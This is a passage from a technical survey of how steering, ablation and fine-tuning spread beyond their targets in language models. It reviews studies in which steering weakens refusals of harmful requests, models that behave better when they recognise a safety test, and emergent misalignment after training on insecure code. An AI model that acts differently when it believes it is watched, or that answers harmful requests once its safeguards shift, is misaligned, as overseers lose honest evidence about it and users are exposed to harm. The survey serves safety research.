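A single pattern, running from terse replies to elaborate ones with more examples, explanation and initiative, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In the same 67 scores on unsteered replies, the strongest pattern accounts for only 9% to 10%. These behaviors therefore vary fairly independently in ordinary use, but steering moves them up and down together. This is mildly encouraging for editing, because it suggests that part of the problem lies in the steering directions rather than in the network. The comparison doesn't prove this, since ordinary replies differ mainly because their prompts differ, while an edit has to change the reply to a fixed prompt.

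### Why similar directions are a poor guide

The cosine between two steering directions can't reliably predict side effects in general, because it is the same in either order and side effects can differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Developers nevertheless often assume that a low cosine means little interference.

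A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has one number for detail, which determines its thoroughness score, and one for doubt, which determines its score for disclosing uncertainty. The thoroughness direction is $(1, 0.3)$, because the thorough example prompts also led to a few more caveats. The uncertainty direction is $(-0.4, 1)$, because the doubtful examples led to shorter answers. The cross-effect matrix is

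$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 \\ -0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine between the directions is about $-0.09$. Like any symmetric measure of similarity, it has the same value in both directions, so it cannot predict both $+0.3$ and $-0.4$. In the real matrices, the plain cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects. The best of several refinements reached 23%, but which refinement was best differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects first to know which to use.

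Asymmetry alone doesn't rule out a surgical edit. In the example, adding the thoroughness direction and subtracting 0.3 times the uncertainty direction gives $(1.12, 0)$, which changes only thoroughness. With many behaviors, this correction requires directions that differ enough in their effects. The number of effective dimensions measures how many patterns carry comparable weight. The real matrices had only 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 after Ong and colleagues shuffled the entries. Mixing these 50 or so directions therefore gives about five strong controls and many weak ones. The weak ones still matter, because about half of the significant effects lay mostly outside the main pattern.

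### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects before steering anything. Their method treats the two behaviors differently. It represents the steered behavior $i$ by the direction $v_i$ that produces it, and the affected behavior $j$ by a probe $r_j$, a direction that best predicts the judge's score for that behavior from activations four or five layers later. A matrix $W$, which they fitted by regression, estimates what a change at the first layer turns into by the time it reaches the later one. The forecast is

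$$\hat M_{ij} = (Wv_i)\cdot r_j.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ gives a different number, as it should. In the example with detail and doubt, nothing happens between the layers, so $W$ changes nothing, and the probes are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The forecasts are exactly $+0.3$ and $-0.4$.

The researchers fitted $W$ and the probes on only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model. They then held out one steered behavior at a time and compared the predicted ranking of its side effects with the measured ranking. The table shows the rank correlations, averaged over the behaviors that the probes could recognize reliably.

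| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar behavior already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast ranks side effects clearly better than the cosine does, but it is still far less accurate than it could be. Most of the error comes from the probes. When the researchers steered the models and recorded the actual change in activations instead of estimating it with $W$, the scores hardly improved on two of them. Probes fitted to measured side effects did much better, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.70, so the activations contain information that the original probes miss.

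Among the tenth of effects that the forecast predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted an increase or a decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common answer. The plain cosine scored 66% to 75% in the same test, and the difference between the forecast and the cosine was not statistically significant.

A behavior's average past sensitivity to steering is a better guide to the largest effects than the forecast, because these effects depend mostly on which behaviors move easily, whatever is being steered. When each method flagged five behaviors, 42% to 54% of those chosen by past sensitivity were among the strongest effects, compared with 25% to 34% of those chosen by the forecast. A developer who has already measured many side effects should therefore start by checking the behaviors that usually move. For a new model without such measurements,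 the forecast gives a rough order for testing.

### Harmless traits and refusals

The side effect that worries developers most is that a steered model may refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters toward traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none of which is explicitly about refusing. They counted how many harmful requests the models answered, with and without simple adversarial wording.

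Steering usually changed the share of harmful requests that models answered by less than 15 percentage points when the adversarial wording was absent. With that wording, some vectors raised the share by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. Steering toward sycophancy generally made models answer harmful requests more often, as one might expect, but steering toward coordinating with other AIs unexpectedly made them answer less often.

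Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap with the refusal direction, a direction they found by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in its effect on safety under one kind of adversarial wording. In the smallest model, it explained 2%. Removing the overlap from each vector before steering reduced the average change in safety by only 11% to 25%, not the nearly complete reduction expected if the overlap were the whole cause.

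These two results are compatible if several directions control refusal, as earlier work suggests. Suppose five directions contribute equally to a vector's effect on safety, and their contributions rise and fall together across vectors. Any one of them then predicts the total perfectly, but removing it eliminates only a fifth of the effect. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and add that later layers may rebuild the removed part.

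Two members of the team, Li and Kasneci, followed this up in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026). They also remove one direction from the steering vector, but they search for the direction instead of using a known one. The goal is to bring refusals of harmful requests back to at least their unsteered level, while keeping the model's outputs on prompts about the trait close to those of the original steering and adding no refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests answered, over three traits and seven ways of presenting the requests.

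| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original steering | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept an average of 88% of the steering effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. They also worked on three kinds of adversarial prompt that the search had not used. They raised the refusal rate on borderline but harmless questions by at most about 3 percentage points over the unsteered models. The search had to enforce that limit. When Li and Kasneci dropped it on Llama, along with the requirement to keep the steering effect, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

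Both studies found that removing the known refusal direction isn't enough. Their conclusions differ on whether a model can be steered without making it less safe. The first study tested only a direction that other researchers had defined for a different purpose, so that direction's failure doesn't show that no correction exists. The second found corrections that work, but on three models and mainly on the three traits that were easiest to steer.

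Li and Kasneci go further and describe the harm to safety as a separable component of the vector, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. Their search could remove any one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the result can point anywhere within a right angle of the original vector. They found another vector that steers about as well and does less damage. That is all a developer needs, but it doesn't mean that the original vector consisted of a useful part and a harmful part.

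Their test of whether to remove one, two, four or eight directions is uninformative for the same reason. Removing one direction gave the best balance of safety and steering. But removing several directions from a single vector subtracts one vector in total, and removing one well-chosen direction would subtract that same vector. The differences in results must therefore come from how well each search went, not from how many dimensions refusal has.

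The correction can also overshoot. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original steering raised the share of harmful requests answered by 10.5 points, and the corrected steering lowered it by 8.8. Most developers would welcome the drop, but it is still a sizable change in a behavior they didn't set out to edit.

It is less clear whether overlap with refusal is a useful warning. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a direction's cosine with their refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal in any of their three models. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, was also in the audit, where overlap explained 85% of the variance. The two teams made their refusal directions differently. One team measured how strictly a model treated borderline requests, and the other measured how many harmful requests it answered under adversarial wording. Until someone tests these differences separately, a low cosine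 with refusal is poor evidence that a steering vector is safe.

### Disturbing the activations less

Other researchers try to limit damage to behavior in general. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the least costly change that still moves an activation far enough toward the target. They scale the activation $h$ and the target direction $d$ to length 1, and choose a new activation $x$, also of length 1, with a fixed value of $d\cdot x$. Among all such vectors, they pick the one that minimizes

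$$(x-h)^\top\,\Sigma\,(x-h).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the second moment of the activations, the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary text. It puts a larger penalty on changes along directions that the model uses heavily.

For example, suppose the target is the first of three axes, and the model uses the second axis so much more than the others that $\Sigma$ has 1, 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The activation starts at $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and has to reach 0.6 on the first axis. Rotating it directly toward the target gives $(0.6, 0.48, 0.64)$, a squared change of 1.83 when weighted by $\Sigma$. Moving it to $(0.6, 0.6, 0.53)$ instead leaves the second axis unchanged and reduces the weighted squared change to 0.43.

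At the same level of steering success, this method preserved up to 20% more accuracy on unrelated tasks than plain addition. But the weighting by $\Sigma$ seems to contribute little. Compared with plain rotation, which also keeps the activation's length fixed, it changed average accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points on four models and steering success by at most about 2 points. Most of the benefit over addition probably comes from keeping the length fixed.

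Weighting by $\Sigma$ also assumes that changes along directions the model hardly uses do little harm. This is questionable, because Ren and colleagues argued that repeated knowledge edits do the most harm along those directions. In support of their measure, Nguyen and colleagues report that accuracy fell steadily as the measured damage rose, with correlations stronger than $-0.9$. However, they varied the damage by changing the steering strength, and stronger steering would raise almost any measure of damage.

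### Keeping attention where it was

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, trace some of the damage to a particular mechanism. An attention head decides how much to read from each token by comparing a query vector $q$ with that token's key vector $k_j$. The score is $q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d'}$, where $d'$ is the number of dimensions, and tokens with higher scores get more attention. Adding $\lambda r$ to the query changes the score of token $j$ by

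$$\frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}.$$

Steering changes a head's attention only when it changes some tokens' scores more than others. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 typically received 80% of a head's attention, and steering often moved attention from them to the rest.

Preventing all such movement also removed most of the steering effect, because the wanted and unwanted effects both come from redirecting attention. Luo and colleagues therefore block only the parts of $r$ that shift attention from the important tokens to the unimportant ones.

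Suppose two important tokens have keys $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and two unimportant ones have keys $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Ignoring constant factors, steering with $r = (-1, 1)$ changes the important tokens' scores by $-1$ and $-3$ and the unimportant ones' by $+1$ and $-1$, so attention shifts away from the important pair. Removing the first coordinate leaves $r = (0, 1)$, which changes the scores by $+1$ and $-1$ in both pairs. Attention can still move within each pair, but if the two tokens in each pair started with equal scores, the pair's total attention stays the same.

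In their experiments, this method reduced the loss of other abilities by a factor of five to seven while keeping over 95% of the steering effect. The method applies to query steering. A vector added to the residual stream also affects the keys and the feed-forward blocks, so its effect on attention is harder to isolate.

### Choosing where to steer

An editor can also steer fewer parts of the network. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) choose attention heads by causal mediation, which measures how much of an effect passes through a given part. They use it to find heads that make a model write in verse.

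1. Ask the same question twice, once with an instruction to answer in prose and once in verse, and save both answers.
2. Run the model on the prose prompt again, but patch in one head's output from the verse prompt.
3. Measure how much more likely the saved verse answer is than the saved prose answer.
4. Repeat for every head, and steer only those with the largest effects.

The steering tests covered three models and the tasks of writing in verse, refusing, and being less sycophantic. Averaged over many steering strengths and numbers of attention heads, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by mediation, 34% with heads chosen by probes, and 27% with random heads. With well-chosen settings, steering 5% of the heads or fewer succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one combination of model and task. Success fell on new datasets. For sycophancy it fell to between 10% and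 30%, although steering even a random 3% of the heads had been enough on the original prompts.

Causal localization was thus more useful here than for editing facts, where Hase and colleagues found that it hardly helped. The advantage is limited to steering a few heads, though. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues note that steering all the heads at once sometimes worked equally well. The word "surgical" in their title describes where they intervene. They required a successful reply to be fluent and relevant, but they did not measure effects on a broad range of other behaviors, and a small set of heads could still influence many of them.

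### Replacing the layer that receives the vector

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, change the network instead of the steering vector. They replace the feed-forward block at the steering layer with a transcoder, a wider network in which few features are active at once, and train it to reproduce the block's output. They also steer it during training, and reward a stronger target behavior under steering, unchanged replies to harmful requests under the same steering, and unchanged outputs without steering. They then freeze the transcoder, discard the vector used in training, and make a new one by an ordinary method.

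Their tests targeted corrigibility, a preference for accepting correction. The table shows the results of steering with a difference of means. Each cell gives the percentage before and after steering. The harmful requests come from datasets not used in training.

| Model | Corrigible answers | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, original | 77.1 → 80.3 | 11.4 → 45.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, replaced layer | 78.5 → 79.5 | 10.9 → 14.5 |
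| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 76.7 → 83.2 | 17.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replaced layer | 79.3 → 82.2 | 16.3 → 14.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, original | 73.2 → 81.5 | 10.9 → 32.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, replaced layer | 78.2 → 84.1 | 11.1 → 12.3 |

The increase in harmful answers nearly disappears after the replacement. This may be partly because the vector has a weaker effect. On Gemma-3-4B, it raised corrigibility by 3.2 points in the original network and by only 1.0 after the replacement. Weaker steering can't explain the whole improvement, though. On Gemma-3-12B, the vector kept more than two-thirds of its effect on corrigibility, while the increase in harmful answers fell from 21.9 points to 1.2.

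The replacement is also an edit. Even without steering, it made Gemma-3-12B 5 points more corrigible, although the training was meant to keep unsteered outputs the same. Its protection is also limited to what Yu and colleagues trained it to protect. Nothing in the training would stop a vector from making replies longer or less polite, except where this showed up in replies to harmful requests.

Their result suggests that collateral effects are not always inevitable, because retraining one layer with the rest of the network frozen made two behaviors much easier to separate. At least for this pair, the entanglement was not a fixed property of the task.

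### Steering in safety tests

Developers also use steering to make safety tests more realistic. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so testers look for a direction that represents this recognition, subtract it, and see whether the model misbehaves more. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes such experiments, and misbehavior became more common in some of them.

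Such a result is hard to interpret without knowing the vector's side effects. The model may misbehave more because it no longer recognizes the test, or because the vector also made it less cautious. The second explanation is plausible because even steering toward traits far removed from refusal, such as self-awareness, changed how many harmful requests models answered.

A random direction of the same length is a common but weak control. Ong and colleagues found that random directions barely changed anything, while directions for real behaviors changed dozens of other behaviors. Almost any meaningful direction would have a larger effect than a random one. A better control uses directions for unrelated concepts, at strengths that disturb ordinary replies about as much as the vector being tested. If misbehavior rises from 2% to 9% with the recognition vector and to 6% with the unrelated ones,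 only about 3 of the 7 percentage points are evidence about recognition.

Testers can also apply the vector to prompts that the model doesn't take for tests. If the vector works only by stopping the model from recognizing tests, it should change behavior little on these prompts. If misbehavior rises as much as it does on recognized tests, the vector is affecting behavior in some other way.

A finding of no change also needs checking. The vector may have failed to remove the model's recognition of the test, since between 15 and 20 of the 67 directions that Ong and colleagues made did not reliably change their target. The model might also stop mentioning the test but still respond to it. Or the vector might make the model refuse more, which would hide that it had become more willing to misbehave. Sending harmless requests in the same runs would reveal the extra refusals.

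## Ablation, and networks that compensate for it

Steering adds something to a model's activations, while ablation removes something. Ablation doesn't require choosing a direction or a strength, but it does require choosing a value to replace the ablated component's output, because the network can't run without one. This choice can change the result.

### What counts as "off"

Suppose an attention head helps a model choose between two names. It outputs 6 when Mary is the right answer and 4 when John is, and a later step subtracts 5, which leaves +1 or −1. There are three common ways to ablate this head.

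- Zero ablation replaces the head's output with 0. The later step then gets −5, a push toward John five times as strong as any real prompt produces.
- Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts, here 5. The later step gets 0, which favors neither name.
- Resample ablation replaces the output with what the head produces on another prompt, chosen at random. The later step gets +1 or −1, and the effect averages out only over many runs.

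Zero ablation assumes that zero is a neutral value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant.

Mean ablation keeps whatever the reference prompts have in common, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Every such sentence repeats one name, and the model uses the repetition as a clue. Averaging over these sentences would have preserved the clue, so the researchers averaged over sentences with three different names.

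Resample ablation replaces a component's activations with values it produced on another prompt. Those values may never occur alongside the rest of the current activations, and they bring in information from the other prompt. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and saw large differences between them.

To remove a direction $v$ of length 1 from an activation $h$, a researcher subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

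$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

This is zero ablation applied to one direction, and it makes the same assumption about zero. It also assumes that the model stores the feature nowhere else. If a plural subject sets two coordinates to 1, removing the first leaves the second for later layers to use. Millière and Buckner describe iterative nullspace projection, which deals with this. It trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, removes the direction the classifier relies on, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. It can remove only what a linear classifier can find, and it may also remove anything correlated with the feature in the training examples.

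### From damage to function

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged, and people who ablate networks reason the same way. If removing an attention head stops a model from translating, the head was presumably for translation.

A single deficit is weak evidence that the ablated part is specific to the lost task, because that task may have been more demanding than the ones that survived. Suppose that translating needs 80% of a shared resource and copying text needs 50%. An ablation that leaves 60% of the resource will stop translation but not copying, even though no part of the model is specific to translation.

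A double dissociation is better evidence. In this pattern, one ablation harms only the first task and another harms only the second. The shared resource can't produce this result, since any damage severe enough to stop copying would stop translation too. The two tasks must therefore depend on at least partly different things.

A developer who only wants to remove translation can settle for the single deficit, but should still worry about copying. Copying now has 60% of the resource and needs 50%, so it passes every test, but the next edit may leave it with too little.

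Even a double dissociation doesn't show what a part is for. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to an exact simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors found in early Apple and Atari machines. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviors: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

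Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the remaining 385 individually stopped exactly one game, so a neuroscientist might conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

No transistor in the chip is dedicated to a particular game. The transistors make up general-purpose parts such as adders, and one can look specific to Donkey Kong if that game needs it and the other two don't. Jonas and Kording point out that the pattern is unlikely to carry over to other games. They think they would have learned more from the experiment if they could have made the chip do one simple thing, such as the same arithmetic operation at every step.

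Removing a "Donkey Kong transistor" meets the definition of a surgical edit for the three games tested, but those tests don't show whether a fourth game would still run. Similarly, if an attention head seems to serve only one of a benchmark's five tasks, removing it could still affect tasks outside the benchmark.

### When another part takes over

The 1,565 transistors whose removal did nothing raise a different problem. Removing a part might have no visible effect because the tested tasks don't need it or, in a language model, because another part makes up for the loss.

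Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, while a backup head B adds nothing. When someone removes A, B starts adding 2. The score therefore falls by only 1, although A was contributing 3.

| Removed | Score | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

Someone who ablates heads one at a time will conclude that A matters a little and B not at all, and will expect performance to fall by 1 when both are removed, but it falls by 3.

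McGrath and colleagues separate the two measurements with terms from causal inference. A's direct effect is the change in the output when A changes and every other component keeps its old value, which here is a loss of 3. Its total effect is the change when the other components are free to respond, which is a loss of 1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

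$$\text{self-repair} = \text{total effect} - \text{direct effect} = -1 - (-3) = 2.$$

Wang and colleagues discovered this compensation by accident. They had identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to pick the name in the store sentence. Three of these, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they removed all three at once, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and they named the eight most influential backup name movers.

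This made it hard to say when their account of the task was complete. With the rest mean-ablated, the 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's performance. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected these 26 heads and the full model very differently. The largest gap was also 87% of the original performance.

Wang and colleagues suspected that networks compensate for ablation because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. When they removed a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

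### Where the compensation comes from

Some of that response came from later attention layers that increased their contribution, as B does in the example. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with a component that adds 1 to a score and a later one that subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no other component has taken over the first one's work.

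Attention heads can also suppress an answer. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that normally make the correct name less likely account for 39% of the self-repair when someone removes the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small.

A third source of compensation is the rescaling before the final word scores, which involves no other component. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the rescaling makes the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 1, and the rescaling after the ablation makes everything else 5% larger. The remaining 9 becomes 9.45, so the measured drop in the score is 0.55 instead of 1.

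Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for about 30% of self-repair, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. For the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model contributed most, zero ablation shrank the residual stream on 100%, mean ablation on 98.75%, and resample ablation on 90.66%. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the right word even though the head had been adding to it.

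Their main experiments used ordinary text instead of special test sentences, with a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They removed one head at a time and found self-repair in many later layers of models from several families. The percentage of a head's contribution that was restored varied by token. It could be slight on one token and more than 100% on the next, so that the model did better without the head.

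It is unclear why training would produce this compensation, since nobody ablates a model in normal use. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer improves the model's current prediction of the next word. On this view, later heads that can copy the name do so only when no earlier head has already copied it into the residual stream they read. In support of this idea, the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and they start copying in the store sentence when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, some heads that do basic jobs, such as continuing a repeated sequence, don't seem to have backups.

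Rushing and Nanda also warn that calling this "repair" may overstate what the network does. Rescaling is just arithmetic, and other cases may be equally uninteresting consequences of activations that no input would produce.

### Finding the backups

Removing a behavior completely means removing its backup components too, and these are hard to detect while the main component is working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can be impossible to find them by measuring one component at a time in the intact network, because a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activations, the same gradients and zero ablation effect.

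They therefore measure how much ablating each of the other heads changes the output, first with the known components present and then with them removed. They count a head as a backup if ablating it has a larger effect once the known components are removed.

On GPT-2 Small, removing the three name movers raised the backups' combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the model's margin for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ranking the heads by how much their contributions grew put a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact network scored 67%, and guessing would score 50%. When the researchers instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, ranking by growth scored only 40%, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

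To confirm that the backups were compensating, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the known backups at their ordinary outputs, so that they couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads that ranked highest by growth instead lowered the margin by 0.90, so the list of known backups was probably incomplete.

The evidence from other settings is weaker. Across 12 further tests on several kinds of heads, growth was positively correlated with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only about 0.12. In each of eight other models, heads chosen by growth completed a known circuit better than random heads did. In five of the eight, they also did better than the model's next most likely heads for the job, which is a more demanding control.

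### Layers that undo each other

Compensation also seems to happen when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the contributions of neighboring layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If each layer built on the last, these directions would be similar or unrelated. Layers further apart did not show this opposition, and the pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi. In one model whose training the researchers could follow, it began to appear only about a fifth of the way through training.

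The researchers tested whether one layer was responding to the other by changing how much of the first layer's contribution reached the second. Doubling it made the second layer's output oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the second layer's output often shifted in the direction of the missing contribution, most strongly in early layers.

The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how a layer responds to small changes along different directions. Along many of the directions that the previous layer used most, the response was close to −1, which cancels the change completely. Along others it was around +0.5, which makes the change half as large again. If a layer writes $(2, 2)$, and the next responds with −1 on the first axis and +0.5 on the second, the stream gains

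$$(2, 2) + (-2, 1) = (0, 3).$$

A steering vector along the first axis would vanish one layer later, and one along the second would grow. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this could be why steering often needs such large strengths, and editors could look for directions that the next layer doesn't change. They haven't tested either idea on steering. If they are right, ablation is also a poor guide to what a layer writes, because the next layer would have removed some of it anyway.

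### Does compensation break modularity?

Biologists met the same difficulty much earlier. Weitzman reports in *Generating robustness* that organisms often show no visible change after researchers delete, or "knock out", a gene. Gu and colleagues examined yeast strains that each lacked one gene and together covered nearly the whole genome. Their results suggested that duplicate genes are one source of backup.

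The philosopher Sandra Mitchell takes such results as evidence against modularity. Cartwright had argued from the design of machines that causes need not be modular. Mitchell's reason is that an organism may reorganize when an experiment removes a gene, so that intervening on one causal relationship changes others. She concludes that biology needs other methods of finding causes.

In *Robustness and Modularity*, Boone answers by distinguishing redundancy from reorganization. An engine with a spare carburetor that comes on when the first fails is redundant, and its other causal relationships stay the same. An engine that turned itself into a diesel after losing a spark plug would be reorganizing. Only reorganization threatens modularity, and Boone argues that many apparent cases of it are feedback loops, which push a system back toward the same result without changing its causal relationships.

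For a neural network, the question has a definite answer, because its equations are available. Here are equations for heads A and B, where $t$ is 3 on prompts that call for a name:

$$A = t, \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(2 - \tfrac{2}{3}A\right), \qquad \text{score} = A + B.$$

Normally $A = 3$ and $B = 0$. Ablating A replaces the first equation with $A = 0$, and the second then gives $B = 2$. B's value changes, but the rules for computing B and the score don't. This is an ordinary effect of one variable on another, and the network is as modular as before.

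What fails is the summary that a researcher would write after watching the network run normally: "A supplies the name and B does nothing," or score $= A$. That equation is right on every prompt that calls for a name, and it gives the wrong answer as soon as someone intervenes. A correct summary that leaves B out would be

$$\text{score} = 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}A,$$

for values of A between 0 and 3. It agrees with the first summary when $A = 3$, so only an intervention can tell them apart.

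Mitchell's argument therefore doesn't apply to a network with frozen weights, though it is a fair warning about descriptions in terms of functions. Boone's feedback loops don't explain the case either, since information in a transformer only moves forward through the layers. A loop does appear once the model writes more than one token, because each token becomes part of its input. The edited models that reasoned their way back to an outdated fact may have used this loop. Further training does change the weights, so a network trained after ablation can reorganize.

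Frozen equations are only partly reassuring to someone editing a model. Deleting B doesn't lower any test score, so the edit looks perfectly surgical. But if a second edit later removes A, the model loses all 3 points instead of 1. Two edits can each pass every test alone and still destroy a behavior together, and their order determines which one gets blamed.

### Functions that do come apart

Functions in a trained model may still be separable, even though networks can compensate for ablation. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, one other attention layer compensated, but the direct contributions of most of the rest hardly changed. They would have changed more if every part of the network depended on every other part.

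Gong and colleagues also measured how much removing the three name movers and the eight known backups changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The average difference was 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no change, compared with 0.24 when they removed eight random heads, instead of the backups, along with the name movers. But an average over unrelated text can hide a loss on particular kinds of sentence. The backups also copy names in ordinary text, so sentences with several people in them are the obvious place to look for such a loss.

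Broader functions separate as well. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports ablations of language neurons and physical-reasoning neurons whose results together have the form of a double dissociation. But the models kept most of their language ability after the language ablation. Either many other neurons contribute to language or some of them compensated, and the accuracy scores don't show which.

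AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a procedure from brain imaging to find similar units without using the tasks themselves. They selected units that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Ablating a small share of these units badly damaged performance on language tests, while ablating the same number of random units did not, so the number of units removed doesn't explain the damage. The result is weaker evidence about what the units are for, because a model that can't process sentences will fail nearly any test given in words. The researchers found comparable units for reasoning and for social understanding in some models but not in others.

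In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorization from reasoning in a model's weights. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction. Averaged over many inputs, curvature is high for directions that matter for many of them and low for directions that matter only for reciting a particular passage. The researchers removed the low-curvature parts of the weights without first specifying which passages the model should forget.

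The edited models recited much less of their training text. They largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions when the prompt contained the answer, but they got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. The network seems to do arithmetic with the same sort of narrow, rarely shared directions that it uses for memorized text, though a developer who thinks of arithmetic as a kind of reasoning would call the loss a collateral effect.

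## Narrow training that spreads, and training that keeps abilities apart

In the edits described so far, a person or a search procedure chose which weights or activations to change. Fine-tuning, training a finished network further on a small set of examples, leaves that choice to gradient descent. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the examples, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The developer supplies examples of the target behavior but usually none of the behavior that should stay the same.

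### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) how far such an edit can spread. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole and no warning, although the user had not asked for insecure code. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Its answers sometimes included praise for Nazis, lies about facts or dangerous medical advice. Researchers call such answers misaligned and the spread emergent misalignment.

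About 20% of the answers were misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate reached 65% when prompts resembled coding tasks.

The original experiment had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause the spread. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational replies have an innocent explanation, whereas someone who secretly adds a security flaw to a stranger's program probably means harm.

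The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Bad advice in any one of these subjects caused broad misalignment, while good advice did not. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, although a reward carries much less information than a written reply.

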